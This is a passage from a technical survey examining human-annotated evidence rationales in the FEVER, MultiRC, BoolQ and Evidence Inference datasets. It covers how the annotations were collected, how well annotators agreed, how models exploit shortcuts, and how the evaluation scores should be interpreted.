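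The drop shows that BERT's predictions did not follow the evidence it received, but phrases in the claims may not be the only cause. Many of the new evidence sentences are false, and BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia. Some errors could therefore come from information learned in pretraining, such as the fact that Tim Roth is English.

Changes to training have helped only partly. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to training claims that went against the usual pattern, such as supported claims containing "failed to", and raised BERT's accuracy to 61.6%. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) corrected the main model using a second model given only the claims, and gained 9.8 points. In a comparison in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), the best result was 66.25%, with a slight loss of accuracy on the ordinary validation set.

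ERASER's validation split includes the source documents for the symmetric test set, so a model trained on ERASER can be tested on that set without having seen those documents in training.

### Sentences that need their context

Annotators read each sentence on its page, so they knew what its pronouns referred to. Thorne and colleagues let them use the page title to work out these references but didn't record when they did. A sentence that was clear to the annotator can therefore be unclear to a model given only that sentence.

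Carton and colleagues give the example of the claim that *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The document's first sentence introduces *No Way Out* as Puff Daddy's debut studio album, and the next says that "it" was released on July 1, 1997. The human rationale includes the release date but not the album title. When their model received only this rationale and the claim, its confidence in its original answer almost vanished, with a sufficiency of 0.005 on their scale, where 1 is best.

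A person would probably guess that "it" means the album in the claim. The model may have failed to make that connection, or the shortened text may have been too unlike its training data. But the rationale is incomplete under the annotation guidelines, which didn't allow annotators to fill gaps with assumptions. A model that selected both sentences would have a better justification, but its token F1, based on the word counts in this example, would be about 0.70 instead of 1.

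Atanasova and colleagues avoid the problem by putting the page title before every evidence sentence. This is easy to do, but it can't supply other missing context, such as an earlier sentence giving the year a paragraph is about.

Such cases don't seem to reduce accuracy much on average. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) found that an ordinary BERT model was about as accurate when given the claim and only the human-marked evidence as when given the full document. When they also trained it on these shortened inputs, it became slightly more accurate with the evidence alone. These results show that models don't need the rest of the document, but they don't show that the marked sentences are sufficient, since the label can often be predicted from the claim alone.

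### Whether the marked evidence is enough

Atanasova and colleagues tested sufficiency more directly by removing parts of the marked evidence. For claims that three models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) had all labelled correctly, they removed either a whole sentence or an optional phrase, such as a date or an adjective. They then chose equal numbers of cases in which all the models kept their verdict, all switched to "not enough information", or disagreed. Three crowd workers judged whether the remaining evidence in each case was still enough, and their agreement across the study's three datasets was 0.81 (Fleiss's kappa). The table shows the results for FEVER.

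| Removed | Models' response | People: still enough | People: not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | All kept their verdict | 81 | 119 |
| Sentence | All switched | 22 | 178 |
| Sentence | Disagreed | 63 | 137 |
| Phrase | All kept their verdict | 149 | 51 |
| Phrase | All switched | 0 | 200 |
| Phrase | Disagreed | 44 | 156 |

All three models often kept their original answer even when people thought an essential sentence had been removed. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the models were relying on patterns in the claims or on knowledge from pretraining. When all three models changed their answer, people nearly always agreed with them.

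People judged some of the marked sentences unnecessary. In 166 of the 600 cases with a sentence removed, they thought the remaining evidence was still enough. They considered the removed sentence irrelevant in 113 of these cases and repetitive in 53. The share of unnecessary sentences can't be applied to FEVER as a whole, because the researchers selected the cases by how the models responded.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on current language models in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. Over several rounds, the model gives a verdict and cites its evidence, and the researchers delete the cited sentences before the model answers again. They think the model should ideally switch to "not enough information" after the first deletion. On FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often kept its verdict instead, and the researchers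 conclude that such models rely partly on what they learned in training.

That explanation is plausible, but FEVER's alternative evidence complicates it. If a page has ten sentences showing that Akshay Kumar is an actor, and the one the model cites is removed each round, the model should keep its verdict for nine rounds. Deng and colleagues therefore expanded the annotated evidence to include sentences that a majority of three language models had identified, before using the data to train models to abstain. Without that step, the training would have penalized some correct verdicts.

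Complete evidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. In the test with small evidence collections, the system built by Pavlíček and colleagues answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the datasets label as supported or refuted. It had received a complete set of marked evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those, the language model abstained, either because it misread the evidence or because the evidence was weaker than the annotators thought. In the other 18, the model gave a verdict and the system's automatic checks overruled it.

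One of the 18 was a FEVER claim that Labor Day is "incapable" of honouring workers' contributions. The system found the sentence that annotators had marked as evidence, which says that the holiday honours those contributions. The model's written reasoning correctly concluded that the claim was refuted, but the model then entered "supported" as its verdict. The checks found no supporting evidence and changed the answer to "not enough information". The system would still have scored full recall against the human evidence.

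## MultiRC: evidence spread over several sentences

Most FEVER claims need only one sentence of evidence. For MultiRC (Multi-Sentence Reading Comprehension), workers wrote questions meant to need at least two. A model is given a short passage, a question and a candidate answer, and predicts whether the answer is correct. Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018) introduced the dataset in *Looking Beyond the Surface*. They thought models could do well on existing reading tests without much understanding, and wanted questions that a model couldn't answer just by matching words.

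### How workers chose the sentences

MultiRC's 871 passages come from news, science textbooks, fiction and four other kinds of source, and average about 14 sentences. Five crowd workers read each passage, and each wrote three to five questions that a reader could answer from the passage but not from any single sentence. They also gave a correct answer and listed the sentences needed to reach it, and these lists became the human rationales. The researchers kept only questions with two to four listed sentences.

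Many workers made mistakes, so Khashabi and colleagues added a filter. For each sentence listed for a question, they asked at least three workers whether that sentence alone was enough to answer it. They dropped the question if a majority said yes for any sentence. In an early trial, their own judgements often differed from the workers'. They then encouraged workers to guess the answer when they thought one sentence was enough. This helped considerably, perhaps because it made workers check whether they knew the answer. Of 9,872 questions, 5,825 count as multi-sentence.

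Three workers then wrote as many correct and incorrect answers as they could think of, and three workers checked the questions and answers for errors. The average question has 5.4 candidate answers, of which 2.6 are correct.

The filter tested only the sentences that the question's writer had listed, so it could miss questions that another sentence in the passage fully answered. When Khashabi and colleagues checked about 60 supposedly multi-sentence questions from an older dataset, MCTest, they tried every sentence in the passage and found that one was enough to answer about half the questions.

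The filter was also applied before the candidate answers were written. Workers had to come up with an answer from one sentence, which is harder than judging a proposed answer. A question can therefore need two sentences to answer, while some of its candidate answers can be judged from only one.

### One rationale for several answers

In one passage, a Mr. Thorndike attends a court hearing, hoping to help a defendant named Spear. A question asks what the judge decided and whether the result pleased Mr. Thorndike. The worker listed two sentences as evidence, one stating that Spear was free and the other that the result "relieved and pleased" Mr. Thorndike. Neither answers both halves of the question. The table shows three of the candidate answers in Hugging Face's *eraser_multi_rc*, a public copy of the ERASER version of the dataset.

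| Candidate answer | Label | Sentences a reader needs to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| "He set Spears free and it pleased Mr. Thorndike" | True | Both |
| "Spear was free" | True | The first |
| "Guilty" | False | The first |

DeYoung and colleagues turned each candidate answer into a separate true/false instance and gave every instance the rationale for its question. All three instances in the table therefore have the same two-sentence rationale, although two of them need only the first sentence. A model that selected only that sentence for "Guilty" would get a token F1 of 0.61.

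Selecting both sentences also reveals little about why a model accepted or rejected an answer. One model could reject "Guilty" and another accept it while both match the human rationale perfectly. The match shows only that both models found the part of the passage the question is about.

Sharing a rationale does have one advantage: unlike in e-SNLI, the position of the marks can't reveal the label.

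The dataset also contains less variety than its size suggests. Its 24,029 training instances come from only 400 documents, and its 4,848 test instances from 83, or about 60 instances per document. In the story about Mr. Thorndike, three similar questions about the judge's view of the law have 16 candidate answers in total, which makes 16 instances with the same three marked sentences as their rationale. A model that chooses the wrong sentences for a passage like this can be penalized many times for one misunderstanding. Scores on the test set are therefore less certain than they would be with 4,848 unrelated instances.

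Some labels are questionable too. When asked how Mr. Thorndike felt about the judgment, "Disappointed" is true but "Disappointment" is false.

### Agreement and baseline results

The workers who wrote MultiRC's questions listed only the sentences they thought each question required, but DeYoung and colleagues treated these lists as more or less exhaustive. Members of the ERASER team marked evidence in 99 documents and compared it with the original lists. Cohen's kappa was 0.728, precision averaged 0.695 and recall averaged 0.910. If these figures treat the original lists as the reference, the team found most of the original evidence, but about 30% of what it marked was new. This suggests that the original lists omit sentences that other careful readers would include.

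The table shows how DeYoung and colleagues' select-then-predict models did on MultiRC.

| Model | Trained on human evidence | Label F1 | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-to-BERT pipeline | Yes | 0.633 | 0.416 | 0.412 |
| Sentence pipeline without BERT | Yes | 0.614 | 0.136 | 0.140 |
| Lei and colleagues' design | Yes | 0.655 | 0.271 | 0.456 |
| Lei and colleagues' design | No | 0.648 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

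BERT-to-BERT's IOU F1 on MultiRC is half its score on FEVER, but the comparison is unfair because the pipeline selects only one sentence and the average MultiRC rationale has about 2.3. Even if the pipeline always chose a sentence that annotators had marked, its recall would be about 0.43 and its IOU F1 about 0.6.

Lei and colleagues' model selected none of the text annotators had marked when it was trained without human evidence, but its label F1 was almost as high as when it was trained with that evidence. The model may have classified many answers from the wording of the question and answer.

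The attribution methods followed the general ERASER pattern. Attention matched the human rationales best, while removing the tokens that LIME ranked highest affected the model's predictions most. AUPRC was 0.244 for attention, 0.224 for gradients and 0.208 for LIME, compared with 0.186 for random scores. On comprehensiveness, where higher is better, LIME scored 0.213, gradients 0.077 and attention 0.036.

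### Finding sentences without evidence labels

In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) used only the correct labels to train models to find evidence sentences in FEVER and MultiRC. Their basic model judges the claim or answer separately with each sentence of the passage. It also judges it once with no sentence, since a model can sometimes guess the label without evidence.

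For each sentence $i$, BERT gives every label a score, and the highest score is the model's confidence $c_i$. Training converts these confidences into weights that add up to 1, then minimises the weighted sum of the prediction errors $l_i$:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\tau}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \sum_i w_i l_i$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the most confident judgement. If $\tau$ is 1 and three sentences have confidences of 4, 1 and 1, their weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The loss then depends mostly on whether the first sentence gives the right label. To keep the loss low, the model has to be confident about sentences that help it predict correctly and less confident about the rest.

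After training, the model selects the sentence with the highest confidence and uses the label predicted from it. That label is therefore predicted from only the selected sentence and the claim (or the question and answer), although the model may use only a few of the sentence's words.

A second version can also select a pair of sentences. Glockner and colleagues trained both versions with and without human evidence. When training with human evidence, they added an objective that rewarded confidence in the marked sentences. The table shows averages over three training runs with different random starting values.

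| Sentences the model can select | Trained on human evidence | FEVER label F1 | FEVER IOU F1 | MultiRC label F1 | MultiRC IOU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | 0.901 | 0.756 | 0.652 | 0.214 |
| One | Yes | 0.907 | 0.873 | 0.674 | 0.461 |
| One or two | No | 0.906 | 0.795 | 0.667 | 0.275 |
| One or two | Yes | 0.911 | 0.868 | 0.655 | 0.514 |

An ordinary BERT model given the full text had a label F1 of 0.902 on FEVER and 0.673 on MultiRC, so restricting the models to one or two sentences reduced their scores only slightly.

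On FEVER, models trained only on labels often found the human evidence. The best one-sentence models trained with and without that evidence gave the same verdict for 93.8% of claims, and chose the same sentence in 86% of those cases. But the models still relied heavily on the claims, and training them to select the right sentence did little to make them use it properly. On Schuster and colleagues' symmetric test set, the label F1 was 0.645 for ordinary BERT, 0.651 for the model trained without human evidence and 0.678 for the model trained with it.

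On MultiRC, the model's selections matched human evidence much less closely and less consistently. In one of the three runs without supervision from human evidence, the one-sentence model never selected a marked sentence, yet its label F1 was 0.609. In the other two runs, about half of its selected sentences were marked. Allowing the model to select two sentences made little difference without supervision, because it chose just one 99% of the time, whereas with supervision it chose two about half the time.

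### Requiring the whole rationale

Glockner and colleagues also used a stricter measure that counts a prediction only if the label is correct and the model selected all the sentences of at least one human rationale. The best models met this standard on 83.9% of FEVER claims but only 7.1% of MultiRC answers. Models that could select only one sentence scored zero on MultiRC because every rationale in that dataset has at least two.

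Glockner and colleagues conclude that, if the MultiRC annotations are exhaustive, the model failed to be right for the right reasons on 92.9% of the answers. That assumption is doubtful because the ERASER team seems to have found evidence beyond those annotations. The measure also requires a model to use every sentence needed for the whole question, even when a reader could reject an answer, such as "Guilty", using only one sentence.

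The low score is also partly due to the model's design, which limits it to two sentences. About 28% of the training instances have three or more marked sentences, so if the test set is similar, the model must fail on over a quarter of it. When Glockner and colleagues required only one marked sentence and the correct label, the same model passed for 55.7% of answers.

### Rejecting an answer because nothing supports it

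Whether a model needs the marked sentences depends partly on whether the answer is true. Glockner and colleagues found that the best one-sentence model trained without human evidence selected a marked sentence 79.4% of the time when it correctly accepted a true answer, but only 36.2% of the time when it correctly rejected a false one. They suggest that the model can reject an answer for lack of support, without finding a sentence that contradicts it.

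To check this, they removed all the marked sentences from the validation passages and tested an ordinary BERT model on the rest. It accepted only 28.4% of the true answers but still rejected 81.8% of the false ones. In the courtroom example, deleting the sentence about Spear's freedom would leave nothing to support "Guilty", so a model could still reasonably reject that answer. Comprehensiveness would then undervalue the correct evidence, as with supported claims in FEVER.

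Training on human evidence raised the share of marked sentences among correct rejections from 36.2% to 80.3% and had little effect on how well the models predicted labels. The models learned to select a sentence related to the question even when they could reject the answer without it.

Glockner and colleagues found further signs of this when the supervised two-sentence model selected the same sentence as the unsupervised one, plus another. When it accepted an answer, the shared sentence alone led to the same prediction 96.8% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the added sentence alone. The added sentence mattered more when the model rejected an answer. They warn that training on human evidence can make a model select sentences it doesn't need, which improves agreement with human annotations but may make the rationale less faithful. They recommend including unanswerable questions in future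 datasets, so that missing support is no longer enough to call an answer false.

### Questions that one sentence can answer

The one-sentence models' success also raises doubts about whether MultiRC requires combining sentences. Glockner and colleagues grouped the test instances by how many of three such models, trained without human evidence, judged them correctly. They then tested ordinary BERT models, which read the full passage, on each group.

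| One-sentence models that were right | Test instances | Label F1 of BERT with the full passage |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2,314 | 0.933 |
| Two | 1,114 | 0.657 |
| One | 779 | 0.439 |
| None | 641 | 0.118 |

BERT did very well where one sentence was enough and badly where it wasn't, even though it had the whole passage. Glockner and colleagues conclude that a high score on MultiRC doesn't show that a model combines information from several sentences.

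Word matching explains part of the models' success. When the one-sentence models accepted an answer, the sentence they chose usually shared many words with it. The researchers built a much simpler classifier that used only two numbers, the selected sentence's word overlap with the question and its overlap with the answer. It reached a label F1 of 0.581 on the test set.

The grouping is weaker evidence than the word-matching result. All these models are versions of BERT trained on the same data, so they would tend to succeed and fail on the same instances for many reasons. Wrong labels could also explain some of the 641 instances that all three models missed, since BERT scores far below chance on them.

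### Judging answers from the evidence alone

The human rationales still help models. Carton and colleagues trained BERT only on full MultiRC passages, then tested it on just the marked sentences with the question and answer. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%. Because true and false answers share the same marked sentences, this gain can't come from the kind of label leak found in e-SNLI.

The model needed most of the rationale to keep its advantage, which disappeared when the researchers randomly removed about 40% of the marked words. This fits Carton and colleagues' earlier suggestion that the marked sentences depend on one another. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. The model got 26% of instances wrong from the human rationale but would have got 27% of those right with the full passage, so relying on the marked sentences sometimes led to wrong answers.

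People did better with the same kind of evidence. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) showed crowd workers a question, a candidate answer and a rationale, but not the rest of the passage. The workers judged whether the answer was correct and rated their confidence and the text's readability. Three people judged each of 100 test instances, and the researchers used the majority answer.

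Jain and colleagues, who developed FRESH, compared human rationales with random text and with text selected by FRESH and by Lei and colleagues' method. FRESH first trains an ordinary classifier and uses its attention weights or gradients to score the words. It then keeps the highest-scoring 20% of each MultiRC passage, either as one unbroken span or as separate words, and trains a new classifier on that text alone.

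| Text shown to readers | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 4) | Readability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationale | 87% | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| FRESH, one span | 69% | 2.78 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, separate words | 65% | 2.60 | 2.50 |
| Lei and colleagues' design, one span | 57% | 2.90 | 3.63 |
| Lei and colleagues' design, separate words | 66% | 2.45 | 2.19 |
| Random, one span | 65% | 2.85 | 3.49 |
| Random, separate words | 58% | 2.56 | 2.39 |

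With 100 instances, the gap between human rationales and the best machine ones is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between FRESH's spans and random spans could be. Readers scored 57% with spans from Lei and colleagues' design, which is about what they would get by rejecting every answer, because 57% of the test answers are false.

FRESH's own classifier had a label F1 of 0.67 with the selected text and 0.68 with the full passage. The selected text preserved the classifier's performance but helped people little more than a random part of the passage did. The classifier may have used word matches or patterns in the answers that readers ignored.

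On film reviews, the same comparison gave 99% for human rationales, 92% for FRESH's spans and 84% for random spans. Random spans from a review often express the reviewer's opinion, but those from a MultiRC passage may be irrelevant to the question.

The machine rationales probably did worse on MultiRC partly because of their form. The sentences needed to answer a question are 2.4 sentences apart on average, and 20% of a passage is only about three sentences long, so a single span will often miss part of the evidence. Separate words can cover all of it but are hard to read. The human rationales were complete sentences from different places in the passage. Jain and colleagues didn't show readers whole sentences selected by a model, so their study can't separate the effect of choosing worse evidence from the effect of presenting it in a worse form.

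## BoolQ: an answer passage recovered from a whole Wikipedia article

BoolQ's questions, such as "Has the UK been hit by a hurricane?", come from people who typed them into Google without knowing the answer, whereas MultiRC's workers wrote theirs with the passage in front of them. Christopher Clark and colleagues, who introduced the dataset in *BoolQ*, wanted questions that nobody had written for a test, because workers asked to write test questions tend to produce ones that need only shallow reasoning.

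### From search queries to passages

Clark and his co-authors took anonymized queries that began with words such as "did", "is" or "can". They kept a query only if Google returned a Wikipedia article among its first five results. An annotator first judged, without seeing the article, whether the question was clear and factual. The annotator then searched the article for a passage with enough information to answer the question and marked the answer yes or no. The dataset leaves out questions that the article didn't answer.

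BoolQ's collection procedure produced about 13,000 questions, and another 3,000 came from Natural Questions, an earlier Google dataset built with the same procedure. About 62% of the answers are yes. The average passage has 108 tokens.

In the original BoolQ task, a model read a question and a passage, then answered yes or no. The passage was input, not an explanation of the answer, and nobody marked which part of it mattered. Clark and his co-authors preferred the passage to the whole article because it was short enough for existing models, and because different paragraphs of an article can give conflicting answers.

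Their quality check also covered only the answers. Three of the researchers agreed on reference answers for 110 questions, and the annotators' answers matched 90% of them. Six of the mismatches were debatable and five were misreadings.

BoolQ has a clear advantage over SNLI and FEVER as a test of explanations because models that saw only the question did very poorly. A model that answers well therefore needs the text, unless it learned the relevant facts in pretraining.

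However, the text doesn't always state the answer. In a sample of questions, fewer than 40% required only recognizing a paraphrase. In 6.6%, the answer depended on something missing from the passage. One question is whether the speed skater Bonnie Blair's daughter made the Olympic team. The passage says that she competed in the trials, and a reader infers that she didn't qualify because the passage would have mentioned it.

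### Rebuilding the articles

To turn BoolQ into a rationale dataset, DeYoung and colleagues needed the full articles around the passages, but the original release didn't include them or say when they were collected. They downloaded a Wikipedia archive from December 20, 2018 and searched it for the text most similar to each passage. The similarity score depends on how many characters must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, and identical texts score 100. They dropped every question whose best match scored below 90, which left 10,661 of about 12,600 questions. Because a match can pass with a few words changed, the recovered passage may differ slightly from the one the annotator read.

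The whole article then became the input, and the passage that had been the input became the human rationale. Articles average almost 3,600 tokens. Each training question has exactly one marked passage, averaging 110 tokens, or about five sentences.

BoolQ is the only ERASER dataset whose splits share documents. The article counts of its three splits add up to 7,904, but only 7,026 of these articles are distinct. A test article can therefore also appear in the training data, although with a different question.

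For 199 test articles, DeYoung and colleagues paid crowd workers to mark all the evidence. The other test questions kept their original passages.

| | Training set | Exhaustively marked test articles |
|---|---|---|
| Article length | About 3,600 tokens on average across the dataset | 800 to 1,500 tokens |
| Who chose the evidence | One annotator looking for an answer | Three crowd workers looking for all the evidence |
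| What they marked | One passage | Everything they considered evidence |

### Training on one passage and testing on all the evidence

A model can learn the training task perfectly and still score badly against the exhaustive marks. Suppose the original annotator chose an opening paragraph of 110 tokens, and the crowd workers later mark one 20-token sentence in that paragraph and another below the paragraph. A model that selects exactly the original paragraph has a precision of 0.18, a recall of 0.50 and a token F1 of 0.27. Its IOU F1 is 0, because the marked sentence covers less than a fifth of the paragraph.

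Now suppose the workers mark three whole paragraphs of 110 tokens each, including the original one. The same selection has perfect precision but a recall of one third, so the score is 0.5 in both cases. The model loses points for selecting too much in the first case and too little in the second.

DeYoung and colleagues don't give the length of the exhaustive marks, so it is hard to tell which case is more typical. Chiang and Lee note that the ERASER paper also omits the detailed instructions given to these workers, which can greatly affect how much people mark.

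A separate annotation project suggests that much of a typical passage isn't needed to answer the question. Rosenthal, Bornea and colleagues (2021), in *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?*, recovered BoolQ articles from the same Wikipedia archive and showed annotators about 500 words around each original passage. Annotators could highlight up to three spans for each answer, and they marked about 1.5 evidence sentences per question, less than a third of the original passage. Because of the 500-word window and the three-span limit, these highlights aren't exhaustive either.

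Rosenthal and colleagues also tested the effect of overly broad training evidence by training models on another question dataset, TyDi QA, and testing them on the new BoolQ sentences. A model trained on whole passages had an F1 of 27.6%. Further training on marked sentences raised this to 31.9%, even though only about 500 questions had such marks. The gain suggests that the length of the training evidence matters, but most of the errors remained.

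### Agreement among the workers

The three crowd workers' marks had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.618 with their majority vote, the lowest in ERASER and just below the 0.619 for the commonsense questions. As with e-SNLI, comparing workers with their own majority raises the figure. The average token F1 was 0.617, which is roughly what a model would score if it marked evidence like a typical worker.

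Working conditions may have contributed. DeYoung and colleagues paid $1.50 per article, and workers took 21 minutes on average, so they earned about $4.30 an hour. ERASER's film-review annotators earned $8.50 an hour. DeYoung and colleagues write that they hadn't expected the task to take so long and that the low rate was unintended. They admitted only workers with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, but Chiang and Lee found that a high approval rate doesn't guarantee careful work.

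Low pay is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Rosenthal and colleagues had similar trouble with full-time annotators who had completed two practice rounds. On BoolQ sentences, their agreement with the annotator who had been closest to the consensus in a trial was only 49.8% F1. This measure is stricter in one respect, since two people agreed only if they chose the same sentence and the same label for whether it supported yes or no.

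The annotators didn't see the official answers, and they sometimes disagreed about the answer itself. They found no answer in the excerpt for 315 of 2,378 questions. On 16% of the 247 questions that all five annotators marked, different people highlighted sentences for opposite answers. One example in the paper is "Was there a year 0?" The usual calendar has no year 0, but astronomical year numbering does.

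Clark and his co-authors avoided many such conflicts by giving models a single passage. ERASER restores the whole article, which brings the conflicts back. An annotator told to mark all the evidence for "no" must decide what to do with a paragraph that supports "yes".

### Why the first scores were so low

The table shows the first results on the ERASER version.

| Model | Trained on human evidence | Label F1 | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
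|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-to-BERT pipeline | Yes | 0.544 | 0.052 | 0.134 |
| Sentence pipeline without BERT | Yes | 0.411 | 0.050 | 0.127 |
| Lei and colleagues' design | Yes | 0.381 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Lei and colleagues' design | No | 0.380 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

These scores are very low. Always answering yes would give a label F1 of about 0.38, so Lei and colleagues' design probably learned little more than that. Marking the entire article as evidence would give a token F1 of about 0.13 if the evidence covers 7% of the text, the average in the validation set. BERT-to-BERT did no better, although it matched the human evidence well on FEVER.

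DeYoung and colleagues don't say whether these scores use the 199 exhaustively marked articles or all 2,817 test questions. The mismatch between training and test evidence may therefore have affected the scores greatly or hardly at all.

The pipeline's design is a likelier cause. If it selects one sentence, as it does on MultiRC, it can't recover a whole paragraph. A correct 20-token sentence from a 110-token passage has an IOU of 0.18, below the threshold of 0.5, and a token F1 of 0.31. This would also explain why adding BERT improved the answers but hardly changed the evidence scores. The answers may also be less accurate because the second network is trained on whole human-annotated passages but at test time receives only what the first network selects.

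Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, could not reproduce the published BERT-to-BERT results. Their run had a token F1 of 0.184 and an IOU F1 of 0.315. They lowered the IOU threshold to 0.1, which the single correct sentence in the example would pass, so their IOU F1 is not comparable with the published figure, which is about a sixth as large.

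Within months, Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues (2020) did far better with a different design in *FiD-Ex*. They used T5, Google's pretrained text-generation model. They numbered each article's sentences and trained the model to write its answer followed by the numbers of the evidence sentences, so it could select as many as it needed. To handle long articles, they split the text into ten chunks, encoded each separately, and let the part of the model that writes the output draw on all ten.

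| Text the model read | Form of the evidence | Accuracy | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chunk of 512 tokens | Sentences written out | 65.4% | 0.459 | 0.469 |
| One chunk of 512 tokens | Sentence numbers | 72.9% | 0.497 | 0.503 |
| Ten chunks | Sentence numbers | 73.7% | 0.516 | 0.525 |
| Ten chunks, with extra training on two other question datasets | Sentence numbers | 76.3% | 0.566 | 0.571 |

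Token F1 is better for comparing this model with BERT-to-BERT, because Lakhotia and colleagues appear to have computed IOU F1 sentence by sentence. Their simplest version scored 0.469 on token F1, compared with 0.134 for BERT-to-BERT. Using ten chunks instead of one added only 0.022. The choice of model therefore mattered much more than article length, which had little effect, at least for this model.

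The small gain from reading more text also means that the marked passage is often near the start of the article. A rule that always selected the opening paragraph might score quite well while ignoring the question. The T5 model outputs its answer before its evidence, so good agreement with the marked passage doesn't show that the answer depended on the selected sentences.

Nobody appears to have published agreement scores on this version for a long-context language model from 2025 or 2026, though such a model could read any of these articles whole. The most recent result seems to be from *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024), which used RoBERTa and gave it only the part of each article whose words best matched the question.

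Yeo and colleagues compared training the model to select sentences using the human passages with training it using labels from a second model. The second model, which had learned from 10% of the human rationales, judged whether each sentence on its own supported or contradicted the claim or answer. The table gives F1 over whole sentences.

| Dataset | Trained on human evidence | Trained on the second model's labels |
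|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.834 | 0.801 |
| MultiRC | 0.641 | 0.564 |
| BoolQ | 0.760 | 0.296 |

The second method nearly matched the first on FEVER but did much worse on BoolQ, where it selected only a fifth as much text as people had marked. Yeo and colleagues think this is because BoolQ passages vary in length and contain sentences that seem unrelated to the question. A model trained on the passages people marked can still learn to select the surrounding paragraph, so much of its advantage may come from learning the form of the annotations rather than from recognising better evidence.

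An error analysis by Lakhotia and colleagues supports this. They examined 50 validation questions on which their best model had not matched the human passage perfectly. In 18, the model's selection overlapped with the passage and was enough to justify the answer. In 15, it contained the whole passage and more, and in another four it was adequate without overlapping. By their judgement, the model had selected enough evidence in about three quarters of these cases.

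One of these questions is whether a woodchuck and a groundhog are the same. The first sentence of the human-annotated passage has the answer: the groundhog is "also known as a woodchuck". The other eight sentences cover more names for the animal and where it lives. A model that selected only the first sentence would have a sentence-level F1 of 0.2.

Another question asks whether "Row, Row, Row Your Boat" is a Masonic poem. The human-selected passage is the article's opening, which describes a nursery rhyme and doesn't mention Masons. The model correctly answered no and selected five sentences about the song's origins, which don't mention Masons either. Its evidence score was 0, although a reader looking for a Masonic connection would probably check the song's origins first.

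## Evidence Inference: expert-marked evidence in clinical trial reports

Evidence Inference has even longer texts than BoolQ, but doctors wrote its questions and marked its evidence. *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues, 2019) aimed to help automate the reviews that summarize medical research. Journals were publishing more than 100 reports of randomized trials a day, and the organizations that combine the findings by hand couldn't keep up.

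Each question names an intervention, a comparator and an outcome. A model must use the full trial report to classify the intervention's effect on the outcome, relative to the comparator, as a significant increase, a significant decrease or no significant difference. It must also find the supporting text. One question compares the diabetes drug liraglutide (the intervention) with rosiglitazone, another diabetes drug, on the ratio of proinsulin to insulin. The answer is a significant decrease, and the marked sentence reports greater reductions in the ratio with both doses of liraglutide than with rosiglitazone or a placebo.

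That sentence would also answer a question about liraglutide and the placebo, but not one about blood sugar after meals, another outcome of the same trial. So the evidence depends on the question as well as the report. In 67% of the reports, at least two questions have different answers. One trial found that the drug infliximab made no significant difference to period pain compared with a placebo, but that patients taking it used significantly more painkillers. A model that answered questions about both outcomes from the report's general tone would get at least one wrong.

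### How doctors wrote and checked the questions

Lehman and colleagues hired 16 doctors through Upwork, a freelancing website. Ten wrote questions, each based on a passage that reported a comparison, and recorded the answer and the passage. One of three other doctors then answered each question independently and marked a supporting passage. One of the remaining three judged whether the question was valid, the answers correct and the evidence reasonable.

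The checkers rejected 3.8% of questions, 6.7% of answers and 7.1% of marked passages. The researchers dropped any question that was invalid or had no acceptable answer or passage. This left 10,137 questions about 2,419 reports.

Despite their medical training, the doctors were inconsistent at first. In a pilot with 93 questions, three of them had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.58. The researchers gave each doctor feedback and let them revise their answers, which raised alpha to 0.84. On 113 new questions, alpha was 0.75 among the three doctors and 0.80 with the question writer. Across the whole dataset, writers and annotators had an alpha of 0.86.

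All these figures measure agreement on the answers, and Lehman and colleagues don't report how often two doctors marked the same text. A checker who only decides whether a passage is reasonable can accept two different passages for one question, so the low rejection rate is evidence that the marks are valid but doesn't show that they are complete.

*Evidence Inference 2.0* (DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) added 2,503 questions, for a total of 12,616 questions about 3,346 reports. Eleven new doctors did the work. The original annotators had first seen only the abstract, but the new ones could search the whole report from the start. Question writers also had to take at least one question from the body of each report. As a result, 63% of the new evidence passages are outside the abstract. Doctors could still answer 48% of the new questions from the abstract alone, so some findings evidently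 appear in both places.

The checkers accepted 96.1% of the passages marked by the new question writer and 88.8% of those marked by the annotators who answered the questions. The writer had an advantage, being able to choose a clear passage first and build the question around it. Agreement between the writer and the annotators on the answers was 0.784, measured by alpha. Version 2.0 also includes a smaller set of 6,375 questions that use only abstracts, for testing models quickly.

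### What the original marks leave out

A trial report often gives the same result several times, such as in the abstract, the results section and the discussion. The original doctors needed only one of these passages. They spent about two and a half minutes on each question, too little time to search a 4,200-word report for every relevant sentence.

For ERASER, which uses the first version of the dataset, DeYoung and colleagues hired four medical professionals to mark all the evidence in 125 documents. Each document took an average of 31 minutes and cost $13. The table compares their marks with the original ones. ERASER's public counts for the exhaustive test subset don't include the number of passages.

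| | Original marks, training set | Original marks, validation set | Exhaustive marks, part of validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 7,958 | 972 | 101 |
| Marked passages | 10,371 | 1,294 | 504 |
| Passages per question | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
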